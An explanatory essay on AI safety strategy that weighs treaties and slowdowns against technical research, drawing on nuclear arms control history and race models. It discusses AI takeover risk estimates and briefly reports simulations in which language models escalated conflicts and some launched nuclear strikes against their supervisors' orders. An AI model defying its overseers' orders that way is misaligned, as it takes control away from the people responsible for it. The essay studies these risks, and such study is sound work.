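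For the same reason, people who are less pessimistic about research have less cause to follow him. One reader of the update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to form an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein showed that they did not need it. A stuck field may be using the wrong concepts, and progress can come quickly when someone finds better ones. The example shows that a breakthrough is possible, but not that one will arrive before powerful AI. In the same discussion, a supporter of MIRI's approach said that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected anyone to solve alignment in time.

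Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also dissented, writing in a note to the update that research was still the institute's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years. She also wanted more of the research to serve regulators, for example by working out how to write safety standards based on sound measurements.

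In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. They conclude that governments should ban its development everywhere. An online supplement, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, addresses the alternative of a single joint project run by governments, with the work banned elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can.

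Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the head of such a project could keep refusing eager scientists for decades. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their fatal test after three earlier attempts had failed, and NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on its last flight after postponing it three times. The supplement suggests that people will tolerate about three delays. Two disasters are not enough to establish such a limit, since nobody keeps a record of the times officials called off a fourth attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know less about institutions than about AI. Their worry would also apply to a ban, because the officials enforcing it would face the same requests for exceptions, year after year, from people promising a cure for cancer.

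### A halt or a verified slowdown

People who want an international agreement on AI disagree about what it should do. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt all frontier work on general AI until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has gathered scientists, faith leaders and politicians behind a prohibition on superintelligence. According to Chase Hardin's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it would last until superintelligence is reliably safe and controllable and has the public's support.

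Others want governments to slow AI development without stopping it. The most detailed plan of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* described their central proposal as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal.

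The report tells a story year by year. The two countries reach their deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Companies keep training AI, but in data centres that both governments can inspect, and they publish their research so that outsiders can check it. The governments set a ceiling on how capable the systems may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as able as the best human experts. These systems then work on alignment under heavy guard for several years, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

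The authors have reasons for not waiting longer. Scott Alexander, who helped to write parts of the report, sets them out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

- The deal may collapse, as several arms control agreements have.
- Either country may be cheating. The authors estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to become decisive.
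- Chips and algorithms will keep improving. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, nobody will be able to check that others are keeping the agreement.

Each of these also counts against a halt that lasts for decades. Supporters of a halt answer that the slower plan still lets the dangerous work go on. One critic of *AI 2040* feared that researchers who publish freely will eventually find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres will then no longer help. He wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other, as governments do with nuclear weapons. AI Futures Project replied in the discussion that such restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, since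 each could then run it without the other finding out.

They also disagreed about what the extra time is for. The *AI 2040* plan would use it to have AI systems do alignment research. Another critic suspected that humanity might be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to make people more intelligent first. The author who replied thought that almost impossible for most of the population within 30 years. A ten-year slowdown may be enough if alignment is hard but within reach of very able AI, but it may only postpone the disaster if alignment is as hard as the critic fears. The authors take that possibility seriously, and one of them said that a halt, which the report includes as an alternative, might even be the better plan.

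Paul Christiano thinks there may be very little time for either safety research or treaties. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development sharply, which would make the true figure lower. In an interview a few days later, he estimated the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

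Besides a treaty, Christiano wanted AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of this work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He reasoned that a company whose secrets had been stolen could not risk slowing down, even if it saw its own models getting out of control. This complicates the case for treaties because, by his reasoning, no one can stop without adequate computer security, which is technical work.

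### Whether this makes treaties tractable

The arguments so far show that something beyond safety methods is needed, but not that it is achievable. Wiesner and York demonstrated that missile defence would fail and concluded that the answer was disarmament. But the failure of one approach doesn't make another more likely to work, and some problems may have neither a technical nor a political solution.

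Necessity does affect the value of the work, though. Suppose a good outcome requires both a working safety method and an agreement to use it. Suppose, too, that the chance of getting the method is 60% and the chance of getting the agreement is 10%, independently of each other. The chance of getting both is:

0.6 × 0.1 = 6%

Raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point, to 11%, brings the combined chance to 6.6%, while raising the chance of a method by one point brings it only to 6.1%. A point on the less likely condition is therefore worth six times as much. But tractability also depends on how much effort each point takes. If it takes ten times as many people to make an agreement one point more likely, research is still the better choice. If the two chances are swapped, as MIRI's view of alignment would suggest, a point on the method is worth more, unless a halt can prevent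 the catastrophe by itself. MIRI believes a halt can do so, at least while it remains in force.

Supporters of an agreement offer little evidence on the cost of a point, and they admit this. *AI 2040* calls its plan a recommendation and does not expect governments to carry it out. Alexander explains that the story assumes America makes only good choices while other countries act in their own interests. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending the right thing to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". *AI 2040* does try to make China's consent believable. It reasons that China shares American fears about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. That argument is sensible, but the story takes American consent for granted.

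Still, by Greenblatt's figures, moving the world from almost no political will to the most he considers would cut the risk of takeover from 75% to 7%. A campaign with a 1% chance of causing that change would lower the expected risk by 0.68 percentage points, which is a great deal for a few hundred people. But no one has shown that the chance would be 1% rather than 0.01%.

The chance may also vary a lot over time. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. MIRI likewise hopes to lay groundwork that governments could use after a serious AI disaster short of extinction. On this view, an extra year of treaty work might achieve almost nothing in most years and a great deal in one. Anyone judging the work by its results in quiet years would then underestimate it, but people would have to prepare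 without knowing whether a crisis would come early enough to help.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, October 2026) describes how opinion among AI safety researchers has shifted. Until about 2023, most thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for a race. Alexander thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, but that some have since gone too far and are giving up on any fallback. If no pause comes, the best remaining plan he can see is for the most careful companies to stop just short of superintelligence and use whatever lead they have to work on alignment. That lead might last six months or only two, and what they achieve in it would depend on how good their alignment teams are.

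## The case for technical people inside arms control, and what nuclear history shows

### Why AI researchers might have to lead

Treaties also need people who understand the technology. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, make this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They are concerned with military AI, from autonomous weapons to systems that advise commanders. Their argument has four steps:

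1. Arms control has reduced past catastrophic risks, because adversaries found agreements that benefited both sides.
2. Its diplomacy and its methods of verification are not ready for military AI, whose risks nobody has fully understood or defined.
3. The present risks of military AI therefore call for new diplomatic approaches and new tools.
4. AI researchers must therefore take a leading role in arms control research, working with experts in diplomacy.

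Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control is unprepared for AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical and let other experts check the result, but nobody has a comparable way to check what an AI model will do. They also cite simulations in which language models acted as the leaders of rival countries. In one set, all five models escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later set of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Those models are now out of date, and a simulation is very different from a real command post. Still, a government's signature on a treaty would mean little if it could not predict what its own systems would do.

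Fujimoto and Benz admit that their first step may be wrong. Some critics think arms control exposes a country's weak points to its enemies, and others think it cannot change the conflicting interests behind a war. The last step is weaker still, because it doesn't follow from the other three. A government that needs to understand AI could hire researchers as advisers and leave diplomats in charge. The argument also doesn't show that an AI researcher would do more good in arms control than on a safety team.

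The best evidence on that last step comes from nuclear weapons, which physicists spent decades trying to control as campaigners and government advisers.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began lobbying for international control of atomic energy a year before the first bomb exploded. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, he had mostly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

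After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb used their sudden fame to campaign. About thirty went to Washington between October and December 1945, where they lobbied politicians and gave interviews and speeches. They wanted civilians to control atomic energy in the United States and an international body to control it worldwide.

The scientists got what they wanted at home. The military backed a bill that would have given it more control over atomic energy. Most of the younger scientists opposed it, although J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and other senior figures supported it. In August 1946 a different law put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists' prestige won them a hearing, but they also had allies in liberal politicians, who generally wanted civilian oversight.

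Scientists also drafted the most detailed plan for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. It was named after two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but Oppenheimer wrote much of it. He first had to teach the others working on it how atomic energy worked, since most of them knew very little.

The group decided that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and do all the dangerous work itself, while countries ran ordinary power plants under licence. The authority would spread its plants over several countries. If the agreement collapsed, each side would have some of them, so no country would have to fear being defenceless.

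The plan also contained a technical mistake. Oppenheimer suggested "denaturing" nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element, so that the fuel could run a reactor but not explode in a bomb. The group relied on this to separate safe uses from dangerous ones, though they admitted that skilled engineers might be able to remove the added isotope. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and it never worked as the group had hoped. Their expert knowledge had made the plan possible, but it also led them to depend on a technique that did not yet exist.

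President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He added swift punishment for violators and took away the great powers' right to veto it. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything of similar value. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, which required the Americans to destroy all their bombs within three months. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

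Better science would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it had more than enough reasons to fail. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, while many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed threatening to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in late 1945, might have changed the result. They also warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case.

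The scientists were often right about the technology and ineffective in politics. Several of them predicted in 1944 and 1945 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, and it tested one in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to take much longer, but the public trusted him because he knew the most secrets. The diplomat George Kennan thought the campaigning scientists were politically as "innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting and kept him away from policy.

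The campaign for civilian control at home also took up scientists' time. In 1946 they spent far more energy on it than on studying the plans for international control, and Baruch's appointment took them by surprise. Zaidi and Dafoe advise today's experts to learn how politics works and to find allies. They suggest that an expert may contribute more by shaping political discussions than by doing a little more research. That is good advice for an expert with some talent for politics. Oppenheimer achieved much more among people who needed his knowledge than in the president's office.

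### The dispute over underground tests

By the late 1950s, many people feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an oral history by former diplomats, includes an interview with Alexander Akalovsky, an American who took part in the negotiations. He remembered big demonstrations in 1958, especially in England. The protesters could demand an end to testing, but governments also wanted to know whether they could catch a country testing in secret.

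Scientists disagreed about whether to stop testing nuclear weapons. According to an article published by the American Institute of Physics (1998), Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence led a small but influential group of physicists who wanted to continue. In 1957 Teller and Lawrence told President Eisenhower that more tests would lead to bombs with much less fallout. The President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members included the physicist Hans Bethe, recommended a ban. Records published by the U.S. State Department show that early in 1958 a panel of government experts could not agree on whether a halt would help or harm the United States militarily.

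That summer, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's once restricted article for the CIA, describes the conference as a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West, although three Soviet allies also sent delegations. Washington put Lawrence on its team alongside scientists who favoured a ban.

Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because the ground vibrations from an explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. The experts nevertheless agreed on a report that recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Even with this network, they expected 20 to 100 earthquakes on land each year to look just like a deep underground explosion of about five kilotons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects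 for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported. Inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious event and search 100 to 200 square kilometres.

The report had an immediate political effect. The day after the conference ended on 21 August 1958, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing at the end of October and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a ban. He had previously insisted on discussing a ban only as part of a larger disarmament deal, according to TIME's *A Test-Ban Primer*.

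Then new data undermined the report. American underground tests that October produced weaker signals than the experts had expected, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, also calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In theory this could make the signal about 300 times weaker, so a five-kiloton explosion would look like one of 17 tons. Bethe, who wanted a ban, checked the calculation and had to explain it to the Soviet delegation in Geneva.

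The Soviet Union resented the attempt to change conclusions that its scientists had already signed. The two governments then argued about how many inspections to allow each year. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering three.

A simple example shows what those numbers meant. Suppose seismologists cannot explain 60 events a year in one country, and ten of those events are secret tests. If inspectors choose three events at random, the chance that they find at least one test is:

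1 − (50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58) = 43%

With seven visits, the chance rises to 74%. But if better instruments let seismologists rule out 40 of the 50 earthquakes, three visits raise it to 89%. In this example, better seismology raises the chance more than four extra inspections would, and a government may accept it more readily than more foreigners on its territory.

The leaders finally avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took only about ten days to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which governments could monitor from a distance. Teller testified against even this treaty, but the Senate approved it.

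Historians give several reasons for the breakthrough that did not require agreement about seismometers. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) emphasises Moscow's fear that West Germany would build nuclear weapons. A ban on tests in the atmosphere would make that much harder. The Cuban missile crisis had also convinced the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that confrontation was not working. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the treaty might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing.

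The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives scientists more of the credit, arguing in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet and American scientists who knew each other helped make a test ban acceptable in Moscow. Both accounts may be partly right. The scientists had shown which kinds of test were easy to monitor, and the crisis gave the leaders a reason to settle for banning those.

Disputes about detection delayed a full ban on nuclear tests, but many officials also wanted new weapons, and better detection could not change that. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as governments had wanted in 1963, and the network proposed in 1958 would have done far better than its designers thought. Yet countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the 1963 treaty.

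### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

In 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting privately at the Pugwash Conferences. Fujimoto and Benz give Pugwash as an example of how scientists can help reduce the role of nuclear weapons in politics. Its members had no power to sign agreements, but they could discuss ideas that their governments were not ready to propose.

One such idea was that missile defence would fuel the arms race, as Wiesner and York also argued. When the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented it at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, many Soviet listeners found it strange, because defending one's own people seems harmless. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defence when he met President Johnson in 1967. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each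 of them to two defensive sites.

Adler (1992) gives American experts much of the credit in *The emergence of cooperation*. He calls them an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what ought to happen. They included physicists who had worked on weapons and economists who applied game theory to conflict. One member, Wiesner, had helped run a government study of defence in the 1950s, which convinced him that no defence could really protect the American people in a nuclear war.

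In Adler's account, experts developed a theory of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. He describes several factions that disagreed about much else but shared some opponents. He says the peace movement, which wanted complete disarmament, also helped by sometimes supporting more modest agreements. So although Adler gives experts a leading part, they still needed a government to adopt their ideas. Evangelista puts more weight on Soviet scientists, who heard the argument at meetings such as Pugwash and took it to their own leaders.

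Cameron gives a more political account. The Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending, and in August 1969 the Senate approved money for a missile defence system by a single vote. President Nixon had wanted the system partly to bargain with, and it now seemed Congress might refuse to pay for other new weapons. By late 1970 he badly needed a foreign policy success, so he sped up the talks and accepted a treaty on missile defence, along with a temporary freeze on missile launchers. In private he shared many of his critics' doubts about the deal.

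These explanations are hard to separate. By the time serious talks began, Soviet negotiators were pressing for limits on missile defence, as they would if scientists had persuaded their leaders. But the Soviet Union also had a selfish reason to want limits, because American technology was better. Several American scientists also influenced the domestic fight by telling the Senate that the system would not work. Experts probably made leaders willing to consider a treaty, while Vietnam and Soviet fears of American technology gave them reasons to want one.

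*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains why such a mixture of motives may be normal. Some people support arms control because they want fewer weapons, others because they want a more stable balance or an advantage over the other side. The ABM Treaty offered something to all three groups. An AI researcher who designs an agreement only to reduce accidents may therefore find too few supporters, unless somebody also shows generals and legislators what they would gain.

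The experts' influence also had limits. Nixon praised stability in public but went ahead with missiles that carried several warheads each, which, according to the theory, could make a first strike more tempting. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the theory's creators, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators counted weapons and neglected what the weapons could do. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that both governments used the experts' language of stability when negotiating START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, but disagreed about what stability required, and that the treaty reflected the American view.

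### Seismometers in Kazakhstan and neutron detectors at missile bases

In 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan's government refused, saying in part that it could not be sure of detecting secret tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, then made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In July 1986 American seismologists began recording near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists gained the right to set up monitoring stations near the American site in Nevada.

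The scientists provided the instruments and data on how well vibrations travel through the rock around the test site. They also showed that the Soviet Union would let foreigners work near one of its most secret places, which many people in Washington had doubted. They worked without the American government's consent, which makes the project one of the best examples of a few technical people changing a debate about treaties.

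But they did need Gorbachev's consent. Evangelista credits the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had direct access to Gorbachev, with much of the Soviet side of the project. He argues that in the Soviet system, an outsider's idea was hard to get to the top but easy to carry out once it got there. Gorbachev also had his own reasons to seek agreement, since the arms race was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy. The project did not bring about a ban. The United States kept testing throughout the Soviet pause, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The Americans had to switch off their instruments during Soviet tests.

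Inspectors used another instrument to carry out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the two countries signed in December 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, and inspectors could not easily tell them apart from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts developed equipment that could distinguish the missiles by measuring the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the base. Without this equipment, inspectors might have had to look inside the missile or take the Soviet Union's word.

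The detectors solved a small problem in a treaty that politicians had already agreed on. NATO had responded to the SS-20 in 1979 by planning to deploy missiles of its own while offering talks. Cameron adds that protests in the United States and Western Europe helped push Reagan towards negotiation. The detectors still mattered, because doubt about a few missiles could have badly damaged relations between the two sides. But a handful of specialists could build and test them, and thousands of physicists would not have brought the treaty about any sooner.

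Fujimoto and Benz use the case to show what is missing for AI. The neutron detector was used to answer a narrow question about a physical object, and both governments had agreed beforehand what the answer would mean. Even if AI researchers invent a good measurement, negotiators will still have to find a question they can answer with it.

### Locks on warheads

Some nuclear safety work needed no treaty. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were at bases where allied soldiers might have been able to seize them. The locks made everyone safer, including the Soviet Union. These locks are the closest nuclear equivalent to a safety method that an AI company can adopt by itself.

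Even so, the locks worked only if the people who handled the weapons used them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, a simple, cheap safeguard failed because its users cared more about speed. The locks also didn't reduce the number of weapons or stop a president from ordering an attack.

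The United States had reason to want the Soviet Union to have locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. US officials publicly described the general idea in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. In the 1990s, the government was much less willing to help China with such technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared several of these attempts to share nuclear safety technology, and found that the outcomes depended largely on how complex the technology was and how much the two countries trusted each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, summarises his findings. A country can explain a simple lock without revealing how its warheads work, but a more complex system requires engineers from both countries to work closely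 together, and each side may learn the other's secrets.

The same problem could arise with AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again want to make a rival safer, but warns that help with safety could also make Chinese AI more capable. It therefore considers it less risky to cooperate on incident reports and risk management procedures than on technical methods. This caution applies less to methods that researchers can publish in full than to those that require access to a company's most advanced models.

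RAND also concludes from the history of the locks that earlier contacts between experts can be critical to later cooperation. A technical person who spends a few years getting to know Chinese researchers may therefore help a safety method spread even if no government signs a treaty about it. But this work suits someone both sides trust, and a brilliant researcher may not have that trust.

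## Whether safety research helps when developers are racing

A method for making AI safe helps only if developers use it, just as a lock makes a warhead safer only if the people who handle the warhead use the lock. During a race, each developer has a reason to skip the method, because a rival that skips it may get ahead.

### Two chances multiplied

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems. Let *p* be the chance that a working safety method exists in time, and *q* the chance that every frontier developer then uses it. The chance of a safe outcome is *p* × *q*, as in the earlier example of a method and an agreement to use it.

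Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.2, so the chance of safety is 10%. Raising *p* by 0.1 adds 2 percentage points to that chance, while raising *q* by 0.1 adds 5. Governments might also agree to halt the development of dangerous AI. If the chance of that is *t*, the chance of safety becomes:

*t* + (1 − *t*)*pq*

Starting from *t* = 0, each percentage point of *t* adds 0.9 points of safety, because in a tenth of cases the world would have been safe without a halt. About 2.2 points of *t* therefore add as much safety as 10 points of *p*. A treaty campaign can be worth as much as a research programme even if it has a much smaller effect on its own goal.

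This calculation assumes that the three chances are independent and that a halt is safe and lasts. Suppose the halt collapses after ten years, but better methods and closer cooperation have by then raised the chance of safety to 40%. Each point of *t* then adds only 0.3 points, so it takes 6.7 points of *t* to match the same research. If the world is no better prepared when the halt ends, the halt only postpones the danger, though the ten extra years would still matter to the people alive then.

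The number of developers has a large effect on *q*. If each of five developers is 90% likely to use a method, and they decide independently, the chance that all five use it is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

With ten developers it is 35%. Five companies that are each 72% likely to use the method give a *q* of about 0.2, so a *q* that low doesn't require the companies to be reckless.

Real developers do not decide independently, because they hire each other's staff and watch the market leader. If the others copied the leader, *q* would stay at 0.9 however many developers there were. Also, in some of Yudkowsky's scenarios, not every developer has to use the method.

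### How cost changes adoption

Treating *p* and *q* as independent underrates research, because researchers can also make a method more efficient. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* divides the problem into technical and social parts, and argues that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. If the most efficient AI is also safe, poor coordination hardly matters. If the safe version is less efficient, people have to agree not to use the unsafe one, which gets harder as the efficiency gap grows.

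According to Arbital, society has a good chance of coping with a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe AI, but is pretty unlikely to cope with a tenfold gap. People who use unsafe AI can reinvest what they earn, so their advantage compounds. A tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply their share of the world's influence by a factor of 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a tiny amount of unsafe investment would soon matter.

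If safe AI performs only slightly worse than unsafe AI, closing the gap takes much less political effort. Engineers generally prefer to work on projects they think are good for people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage, and the country with the most efficient AI industry could close the rest of the gap with light regulation. If unsafe AI is many times better, governments would have to stop people from using it instead of the legal alternative. Arbital describes success as unlikely and compares the task to nuclear disarmament.

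Researchers therefore do the most good by making safe AI nearly as efficient as unsafe AI. Raising its relative efficiency from 10% to 90% is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%, and closing the last few percentage points matters less. The exception is a developer so far ahead that it can use a very inefficient method and keep its lead. If it needs ten weeks instead of one to reach a decisive position, it can accept the delay as long as no rival will get there first.

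In the simple model, suppose one team raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 with a method as expensive as the existing ones. This adds 2 percentage points to the chance of safety. Another team leaves *p* unchanged but makes the method so cheap that *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which adds 15 points. The second team's work is technical, but its benefit comes entirely through *q*, which looks at first like the politicians' half of the problem.

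Nobody has measured how *q* responds to the alignment tax, and Shlegeris's bet that developers would accept a 10% tax is one engineer's judgement. Redwood Research also cautions that lost usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one. A company may reject a method that barely reduces usefulness because adopting it would mean admitting that its product is dangerous.

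### Racing to the precipice

To predict when developers will take precautions, one has to know what they gain by skipping them. The best-known model of this is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
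- *µ* shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

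Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when:

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*)

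If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with both enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*).

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes few precautions when its lead over the second team, *Δ*, is small. To catch up, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by *Δ*, which stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*.

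With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always helps, and ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

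Lowering the alignment tax has exactly the same effect as raising *µ*. In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, and if researchers halve that loss, the effect is the same as doubling *µ*. Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little to change *µ* itself, except perhaps by steering research towards kinds of AI where risk-taking brings little reward.

If two fierce rivals know nothing about capabilities, halving how much a safety method slows them down cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. With five such rivals, halving the slowdown only cuts the chance from 80% to 60%, and the slowdown would have to fall to a fifth of its original size to bring the chance to zero. If two fierce rivals know everyone's capability, halving the slowdown cuts the chance from 67% to 42%. So the more developers there are and the more they fear each other, the less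 a method can slow them down if they are all to use it fully.

The model simplifies the race by assuming that each team decides only once, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A real developer may cut corners on safety because it underestimates the danger, and a convincing test could then make it more careful even if its incentives stayed the same.

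### When better methods lead to more risk

A developer can also use an improvement in safety to build a more powerful system instead of reducing risk. Similarly, drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies this idea to AI, using a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and four co-authors. The model relates an AI system's performance to the safety a developer can achieve at that level. After a breakthrough in safety research, a company could build the same system with less risk or a more powerful system with the same risk. Competition gives it a reason to build the more powerful one.

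When people take more risks because they wear seat belts, they usually lose only part of the safety benefit, but in an AI race the extra risk-taking could cancel all the benefit of safety research. Modeling Cooperation describes a scenario in which every company and government knows about a cheap alignment method, yet AI systems are just as dangerous a few years later.

Safety research is much more certain to help when companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. They cannot easily trade extra safety for extra performance, so an improvement in safety reduces the risk. Fairly careful companies are the most likely to waste a small improvement. For example, a company that is holding back a powerful model because it seems unsafe might release it after a modest advance in safety, taking a risk it had previously avoided.

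*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines a case in which overall risk rises. Two states compete to use a new technology that gives the winner a decisive advantage. They learn more about it over time, and at the highest of three levels of knowledge it becomes perfectly safe. Until then, each state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or risk using the strongest version it can build. An accident caused by either state harms both.

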